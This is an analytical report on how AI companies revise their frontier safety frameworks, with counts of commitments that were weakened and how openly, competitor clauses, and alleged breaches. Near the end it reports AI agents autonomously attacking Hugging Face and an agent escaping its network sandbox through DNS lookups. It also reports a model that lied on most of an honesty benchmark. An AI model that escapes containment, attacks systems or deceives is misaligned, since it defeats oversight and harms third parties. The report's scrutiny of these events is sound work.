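xAI gave outsiders the least help. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and revised it four times by the end of June 2026, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of the revisions.

The August 2025 revision weakened a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. The new text lists information that xAI "may also provide", which leaves the company free to disclose none of it.

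In the December 2025 version of its safety framework, xAI's condition for deploying a model was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that tests whether models lie. This limit was lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and still pass. But anyone could see what the limit was, and xAI said it planned to add more such thresholds. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable by applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security.

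OpenAI uses similar terms in the document it wrote for the European code, so xAI may have been adapting its framework to the same rules, which would be an innocent explanation. The new approach could also cover more risks than a single test of honesty, but outsiders have lost a figure they could check.

xAI's June revision weakened 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten. California's law, in force by then, requires developers to explain a "material modification" but doesn't define the term, so xAI might argue that its changes didn't qualify. xAI may also have published an explanation that Zhu missed. Either way, a competitor would have had to compare the two documents line by line to see what had changed.

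### How the competitor clauses compare

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues reviewed the frameworks and found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly judged their models' risks relative to those of competitors' models. This is a way of measuring *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Companies often have good reason to measure marginal risk, for example by asking whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine would. Using a competitor's model as the baseline is more unusual. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that another airline had killed more passengers.

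| Company and date | What can justify weaker safeguards | Conditions in the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The five listed above |
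| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threat would exist without Meta's model | None |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | The model adds little to what existing tools already offer | None |

Meta's version is easy to miss because it is part of a definition. In its 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival had already released a model that could help someone cause the same catastrophe, the catastrophe could happen without Meta's model, which might then no longer count as critical. Meta wouldn't need to invoke an exception or tell anyone. Williams and colleagues caution that it's unclear how Meta applied the definition.

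OpenAI's clause is the most useful of these to a rival trying to predict what will happen, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause. Under their provisions, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could weaken their safeguards on the basis of an internal assessment alone. The brief does not list xAI among the companies with such a provision, but xAI has loosened its framework several times without one.

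### How small increases add up

Anthropic and OpenAI both justified their clauses by arguing that their own contribution to the total risk would be small. Williams and colleagues reply that each company could be right about this and the total could still rise a lot.

In a hypothetical group of six developers, the least careful releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The other five have better safeguards, and each of their models has a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 1.5%. Each of the five then decides that its strict safeguards achieve little while the riskier model is available, and lets its own risk rise to 0.6%. Each has added only half a percentage point and is still more careful than the sixth, but the total chance is now about 3.9%, more than two and a half times what it was.

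The increases also become harder to notice. The first of the five companies raises the total by a third, but the last raises it by only about 14%, because the total is already higher. If each company compares its decision with the situation at the time, the later ones will find it easier to call their increase small. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

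OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival wouldn't prevent this, since all five companies in the example keep that promise. Its condition about overall risk might prevent it, but only if OpenAI measured the increase from the original 1.5% and counted what the other companies were doing.

The example assumes that the risks are independent, which is more plausible for some dangers than others. Each additional poorly protected model is another chance for a model to escape human control, and accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of people who use the models. But a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon may need only one unprotected model, so a second may add little risk.

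Even for misuse, the brief argues, this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using two models together. But he might stick with a famous model because he has never heard of the unprotected one, or use each model for the part of the task it does best.

### The case for following rivals

There is still a good case for some of these clauses. If anyone can download a model that helps with an attack, a company that blocks the same help in its own model may protect nobody. It will also turn away legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers, who will then use the unprotected model. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back safeguards seems reasonable in this situation, but doubt that companies can reliably tell when they are in it.

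A different argument is that a careful developer that stops may let a careless one take the lead. In a November 30, 2026 post, OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It has not yet specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough.

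These two arguments support different clauses. The first is a reason to drop safeguards that no longer protect anyone, even if keeping them wouldn't put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The second is a reason not to pause for long, but it doesn't justify dropping safeguards that barely slow a company down. The second would also apply before a rival's model is available to anyone, when the first is weakest.

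Anthropic and OpenAI relied on the first argument in their frameworks. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about losing ground to competitors, but they did not find this stated explicitly in any framework. Anthropic has since made the second argument openly, in version 3.0 of its policy. This is more candid, and rivals can also learn more from it, because a company that admits it worries about falling behind will probably loosen its safeguards when a competitor gets close, whether or not the competitor's model is dangerous.

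A company that uses its clause could also lose the trust of customers or staff. Williams and colleagues think it might face greater legal liability if it had recognized a danger, protected people against it and then removed the protection.

### Did Anthropic's change spread?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and four other developers published revised frameworks in the next five months. Meta relaxed its release rule on April 7, and Google published a mostly stricter version of its framework on April 17. xAI dropped its numerical limit on June 30. On July 7, Naver dropped its plan to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, and adopted separate criteria for context, use and impact. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework.

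Meta's change looks most like Anthropic's, since both companies gave up a firm rule against going ahead and promised more documentation and analysis. But Meta published its new policy only six weeks after Anthropic did, and the document runs to more than 40 pages, so Meta had probably started it before Anthropic published. Companies also had other reasons to revise at that time. California's law had taken effect in January, and the European code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Microsoft had loosened its framework three weeks before Anthropic, reducing its reviews from every six months to every twelve, and said it was aligning them with regulation.

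Google's revision is some evidence against a general collapse of safety commitments, because Google could have followed Anthropic but mostly tightened its policy. OpenAI's pauses in August are also evidence against this, though they came after a serious incident. The record after February 2026 doesn't show that Anthropic's reversal caused others, but it doesn't rule this out. A company could have felt freer to loosen a rule after seeing Anthropic survive the criticism, and would have had little reason to say so.

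There is better evidence that competitor clauses spread. Anthropic adopted its broad exception in October 2024, Google made its protocols depend on other companies in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. OpenAI had studied its competitors' policies. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, it notes that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that two kinds of report it was adopting parallel those in "Anthropic's updated RSP". That RSP already contained Anthropic's exception.

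OpenAI does not say that it borrowed the exception too, and its clause has stricter conditions. METR had suggested something similar in 2023, so the companies may have drawn on a common source. But Anthropic's earlier clause presumably made it easier for OpenAI to present its own as normal practice for a careful developer.

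## How often do revisions weaken promises, and how visible is it?

Reporters and critics tend to notice the most striking reversals, so the cases described so far may not be typical. Finding out how often companies loosen their promises requires comparing whole documents, including the parts nobody wrote about. Zhu did this for the twelve developers that had published a safety framework by September 2026. In the revisions Zhu traced, companies loosened existing commitments about three times as often as they tightened them. Readers who relied only on the companies' own accounts of these revisions could not have identified most of the changes.

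### How the count works

Zhu collected 43 framework files, along with the changelogs and announcements in which companies explained their revisions. Five developers, including Amazon and Nvidia, had published only one version, so they had no revisions to compare. The other seven had produced nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full and mostly left out smaller updates to Anthropic's policy.

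The unit counted is a commitment, which is any statement that binds a company to a practice, however weakly. "We may consult outside experts" counts. So does "we test every model", because describing a current practice in a policy amounts to promising to continue it. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count.

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one, to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu then recorded commitments that were new in the newer version as additions, which brought the list to 710 commitments.

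The results include only material changes. If a company drops an item from a list that begins with "including", Zhu counts the change as material, because the company had promised to cover everything on the list. Zhu doesn't count the change if the list begins with "for example".

Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was *announced*. It was *partly announced* if the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without making clear how it had moved. It was *silent* if the company hadn't mentioned even the group. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

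strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

### Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained 69 commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 26, for a total of 86 material changes.

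Anthropic announced 28 of these changes. For example, it removed its promise to delete the weights of a model it couldn't secure, which counts as announced because the company explained that it was giving up unilateral commitments of this kind. It partly announced another 31. In one case, it announced reports every three to six months but did not mention that a fourfold rise in effective compute would no longer trigger a new round of tests. It did not announce the remaining 27, which include the removal of its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

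The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31%. Anthropic explained the main point of the revision at length, so readers could easily have understood it. But they could have identified only a third of the individual changes without comparing the two documents themselves.

### How often companies loosened a commitment

The table gives Zhu's results for all twelve pairs. "Loosened" covers commitments that the company weakened, removed or relocated.

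| New version | Existing commitments | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
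| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

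The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) loosened the commitment. No single company accounts for this. The share falls to 67% if Anthropic, which made the most changes, is excluded, and stays between 73% and 78% if any one of the others is excluded instead.

Some of Zhu's counting rules raise the figure slightly. When a change tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out the 54 changes of this kind lowers the share to 70%. Zhu also counted moving a commitment to another document as a weakening, although the commitment may have become stronger if the new document is legally binding. Leaving out the eight moves makes almost no difference.

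The 75% figure also leaves out 173 additions. Counting them all as strengthening would lower the share of changes that loosened something to about 48%. That would probably be too generous, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition. Still, companies were adding commitments to their frameworks while loosening many of the old ones. A regulator who wants companies to manage risks more thoroughly might be fairly pleased with this, but a rival that had planned around a particular promise gains little from a new promise about something else.

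The 75% figure leaves out commitments that stayed the same, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all promises weaken. The older versions contained 536 commitments, and the companies loosened 43% of them in the next version. The 43% figure is closer to what a rival needs to estimate how likely a company is to keep its word.

The 43% figure is still a crude guide because the results vary so much. Anthropic loosened 81% of its existing commitments in version 3.0, while xAI loosened about 2% in each of its two smallest revisions. The gap between versions ranges from ten days at xAI to two years at Naver. The figure is also probably too high for an ordinary update. Zhu separately traced version 3.1, one of Anthropic's smaller updates, and found that it weakened only four of 60 existing commitments.

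### How much of this the companies disclosed

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation from the company. They contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading, about a third of the total, were partly announced, so a careful reader would have known roughly where to look but not what had changed.

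These rates exclude xAI, which published no explanation for any of its revisions. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure how complete companies' explanations are, but it leaves out the company that told readers least. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Longer explanations didn't make changes much easier to identify. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about 14,000 words long, and Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358. Yet readers of Google's account could have identified about half of the changes, compared with a third for Anthropic's. The number of separate items in a company's account seems to matter more than its length, although eight revisions are too few to be confident about this. Zhu also found a strict rate of 61% for itemized changelogs and 70% for ordinary prose, a gap that could easily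 be due to chance.

A *redline* is a marked-up document that shows every textual change between two versions. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. The redline for version 3.1 marks all five material changes, whereas Anthropic's written summaries clearly identify only three. Readers still have to work out which edits matter, because a redline marks a new date the same way as a new loophole.

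The rates are this high partly because companies tend to describe revisions by theme, while Zhu counts individual commitments. If a company changes five related rules and its changelog clearly describes only one, Zhu records the other four as changes a reader couldn't identify. Zhu also repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. These lower rates suit readers who only want to know which parts of a framework have changed, but the original rates are more relevant to anyone relying on a particular commitment.

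### Are companies quieter about bad news?

On the strict reading, 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Loosening changes were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. The exception was Anthropic's version 2.0, where strengthening changes were more often silent.

But the gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, where the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to leave a strengthened commitment unannounced as a loosened one, but they described the loosened ones more vaguely. They partly announced 37% of loosened commitments, compared with 22% of strengthened ones. For instance, when Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, it wrote that it was "adjusting" the schedule.

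Zhu stresses that a silent revision need not be deliberate. One of the two possible explanations Zhu offers draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan described how specialization can prevent anyone in an organization from seeing the whole of what it is doing. A changelog's author may likewise know only about the changes the company set out to make. This would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they are vaguer about bad news.

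Zhu thinks the vagueness fits better with what sociologists call decoupling, in which the structure an organization shows outsiders drifts away from what it does. Such an organization would advertise its new procedures and talk less about what it had given up. This could happen even if nobody was hiding anything. The people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new procedures, perhaps because they designed them.

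Other results in the study also make concealment a poor general explanation. On the strict reading, 62% of the companies' additions were silent, even though listing them would have made the companies look good. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced some of their most damaging changes, including Meta's relaxed release rule and OpenAI's competitor clause. But Google was far more open about the commitments it strengthened in version 3.1 than about the six it weakened. Six is a small number, but a rival would be right to read Google's next changelog with some suspicion.

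A low rate can also hide an important omission. Anthropic's version 2.0 has one of the lowest lenient rates in the study, with only twelve of its 79 changes unmentioned. But one of the twelve gave Anthropic ways to avoid pausing when its safeguards weren't ready, and a competitor would have cared more about that change than about most of the others combined.

### Files that changed under the same name

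Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework without changing its version label. Most were harmless. For example, Google corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken text. Only Meta's March 2025 replacement contained material changes, the two described earlier. But outsiders could tell whether a change was material only by comparing copies of the files, and Zhu often had to get the earlier copy from the Internet Archive.

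The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, published between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. Outsiders can read the company's account of what changed but have no way to check it. Anthropic uses the framework to comply with California's law, so the state could once have enforced the missing versions.

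### How reliable are these figures?

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. A Claude model helped code the 710 commitments the first time, and Claude models did the later checks. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, but the results are unfavorable to it. By Zhu's count, 88% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments loosened them.

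The coders mostly agreed on whether a change was material and which way it went, but had more trouble separating announced changes from partly announced ones. Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty commitments and measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On how fully the company had announced each change, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

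This matters for the strict rate, which depends on that distinction, but the disagreements partly canceled out. The two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The share of loosening was 77% and 78% under the models' codes, compared with 85% under Zhu's. So the study may overstate both problems by a few percentage points, but its main findings would still hold.

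The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the commitments on which repeated runs of the coding had disagreed, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. Zhu published both sets of results, so readers can see how much depended on these judgments. The strict rate probably deserves more weight, and is better described as the share of changes that readers couldn't clearly identify than as the share that companies hid.

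The sample is also effectively small, because its hundreds of changes come from eight explanations by six companies, and changes within one document aren't independent of each other. The comparison between good and bad news relies on only 54 strengthened commitments, two of them from OpenAI.

Zhu has no comparable figure for other documents of this kind, either. Perhaps 64% is normal for any organization that revises a long technical policy. If so, the finding would still matter to someone relying on a framework, but it would reveal little about AI companies in particular.

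### Scores, logs and expert panels

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on every criterion would score only 54%. Even before the revisions of 2026, then, these companies had promised much less than SaferAI would expect from a high-risk industry.

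xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points. xAI's August 2025 version scored lower on outside checks and on reporting problems to the authorities, among other things. Google's September 2025 version scored lower on how precisely it defined its thresholds and on who advises on decisions and challenges them.

SaferAI also noted the timing of one revision, which Zhu's count doesn't capture. In August 2025, xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but it published none.

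An outside standard can show whether a lost commitment was worth having. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, set up a workstream to look for new categories of risk. By the time of SaferAI's study, nine of the twelve companies scored zero for promising to look for unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. But SaferAI checked only whether companies had made commitments, not whether the commitments were good, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold set far too high. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

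The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a log called the Watchtower. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, explains that it tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, so it can pick up events that nobody would find by comparing two versions of a framework. Anthropic didn't change its Responsible Scaling Policy when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, but by publishing the new document it chose which of its promises the state could enforce. Gallagher argues that this document was much thinner than the existing policy because it defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

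A log of this kind can't show how common such events are, because the Midas Project looks for failures and nobody records the occasions when a company kept a promise. Gallagher concludes that companies seem to set aside any commitment that interferes with releasing a model. The cases support only the weaker claim that this has happened at several leading companies.

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. According to the institute's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally.

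This finding rests on less evidence than it might seem. According to the detailed results, one reviewer criticized Anthropic's retreat, and the claims about OpenAI, Google and Meta all came from a single reviewer's comments. The panel did not measure changes in wording, reviewers could weigh the evidence as they liked, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. However, other evidence clearly supports the finding for Anthropic, which dropped its general promise to pause, and for Meta, which relaxed its rule against releasing high-risk models.

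The index's grades are a poor guide to reversals, and a government that followed only the grades could have missed both Anthropic's and Meta's. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it dropped its promise to pause, and Meta's rose from D to D+ in the edition after its new release rule. Both companies had also made changes that the reviewers valued, such as Anthropic's outside reviews and Meta's more detailed work on threats.

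### Where the assessments agree

Three of the four sources criticize Anthropic's version 3.0. The fourth, SaferAI, had finished its scoring by then and praised the company for explaining its reasons. SaferAI and Zhu both found that xAI loosened its framework in August 2025 and that Google did so a month later. But the sources are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Zhu used several of SaferAI's findings as worked examples when setting the coding rules, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

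Zhu and the Future of Life Institute differ most over Google. By Zhu's count, version 3.1 mostly tightened the company's policy. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence covers the same version, urged Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Both could be right, since a company can improve many of its procedures and still give up its promise to pause. Zhu's count is more useful for judging how carefully Google tests its models, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what has happened to that promise.

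The reviewer's comment about OpenAI concerned only the competitor clause. OpenAI's framework still required the company to halt development at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra a month after the index appeared.

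## Do companies act as their promises say?

A rival that compares every version of a framework will know what a company currently promises, but not whether the company keeps those promises. Companies can ignore promises they haven't withdrawn. They can also hold back when nothing they have published requires it, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### Checking the White House commitments

By July 2024, when Apple joined, sixteen companies had made the voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that each company had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights,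 had a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had been a signatory for only five months, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this, and the other five averaged a little over 50%.

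A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so these figures don't show that companies broke almost half of their promises. A company that did everything it promised but published nothing about it would have scored zero throughout. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Silence about security is especially easy to excuse, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights might help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard.

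In other ways the scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it followed only loosely. Companies also earned points for things they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making each commitment, companies report what they have done about it, partly so that readers can tell whether the promise changed anything.

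The wording of the commitments makes compliance even harder to judge. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, but when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. One signatory's promises could therefore cover a kind of release that another's did not.

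The 53% figure is closer to the share of promises that an outsider could confirm, so a rival shouldn't use it as its estimate of *q*, the probability that a company will keep its promise. The figure is still useful, because a rival that can't confirm a promise will also be slow to notice if the company breaks it.

### Alleged breaches of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are more specific, so critics can sometimes point to a release that seems to break one. Gallagher describes three such cases from the Midas Project's log.

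The clearest example involves xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. Regardless of who is right about the risk, someone who had read the rule as Gallagher describes it would not have expected the release.

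In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time required safeguards for such a model against misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. According to Gallagher, the company responded that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

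OpenAI says it has no robust way to test whether a model can work independently for long periods. If the safeguards are required only if a model has that ability, OpenAI might never find that it needs them. Even if OpenAI's reading of the wording is right, that would not help a competitor who had counted on the safeguards.

The third case is weaker. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A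 week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But if Google did run the further tests, it may have kept its promise and not published the results.

xAI's departure from its rule was the easiest to show because the rule contained a number, and xAI removed that number in June 2026. OpenAI and Google could defend themselves by disputing what vaguer terms meant or which model they applied to. A company that wants to avoid accusations of breach therefore has a reason to write vaguely, whether or not it intends to behave badly. California's law doesn't remove this incentive, since the state also has to work out what a framework requires. Its maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is also tiny for a company the size of OpenAI.

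There is less evidence about the Seoul pledges. Gallagher counts xAI as six months late in publishing its framework, because the draft it produced for the February 2025 deadline consisted largely of placeholders. Other signatories have published nothing, which is a worse failing. She also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks were still limited, so nobody can yet say how often companies comply.

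### Promises that Anthropic kept

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as its policy said it would for a model that might be dangerous enough to need them. The company said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included filters to block help with biological weapons. These filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks on uncertain evidence, when it could have argued that the model was still some way below the threshold.

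On the other hand, it kept the promise only as the text then stood, having narrowed the ASL-3 security standard earlier that month.

Anthropic has also met two of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, though it never treated those goals as firm promises. But one of the two was only to launch research into better security, which is much easier than improving security.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

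Anthropic took a much larger risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling, describes what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, and OpenAI signed its own classified agreement the next day.

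President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A judge in San Francisco blocked the wider ban in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's label in place while it considered the case. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

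The two courts reached opposite conclusions because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic of the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after labeling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. It accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

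The ruling makes similar stands riskier for other companies. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being named a threat to national security. CCIA, a technology industry association, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now use a law against foreign sabotage to pressure its own suppliers. A company's promise to limit military use is harder to believe if keeping it could get the company blacklisted.

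For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it cared about these two limits. A company that had adopted them for publicity would probably have given them up when Hegseth set his deadline. The refusal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic will keep its other promises. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the general promise to pause, took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei, the same week that Anthropic held to its limit on autonomous weapons.

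The limits are also narrow. In the court case, the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Either way, the company was not refusing to take part in military operations, and neither of its two limits would clearly have ruled out this one.

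Anthropic could also afford the fight better than most companies. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was over $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The label may have cost Anthropic far more than the contract by driving away contractors, but the company kept growing. A smaller developer that depended on government work might not have survived the same decision.

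### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training its most advanced models twice in the summer and fall of 2026. On July 20 it discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, and later that month it stopped training for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). It announced this pause on August 18, saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

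The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed some of this work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, and said the delay would affect later ones.

On September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It used the service that looks up website addresses, which OpenAI had left open. OpenAI paused training again and said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

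OpenAI's framework partly explains the first pause, because the company suspected Astra had reached the Critical threshold. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨).

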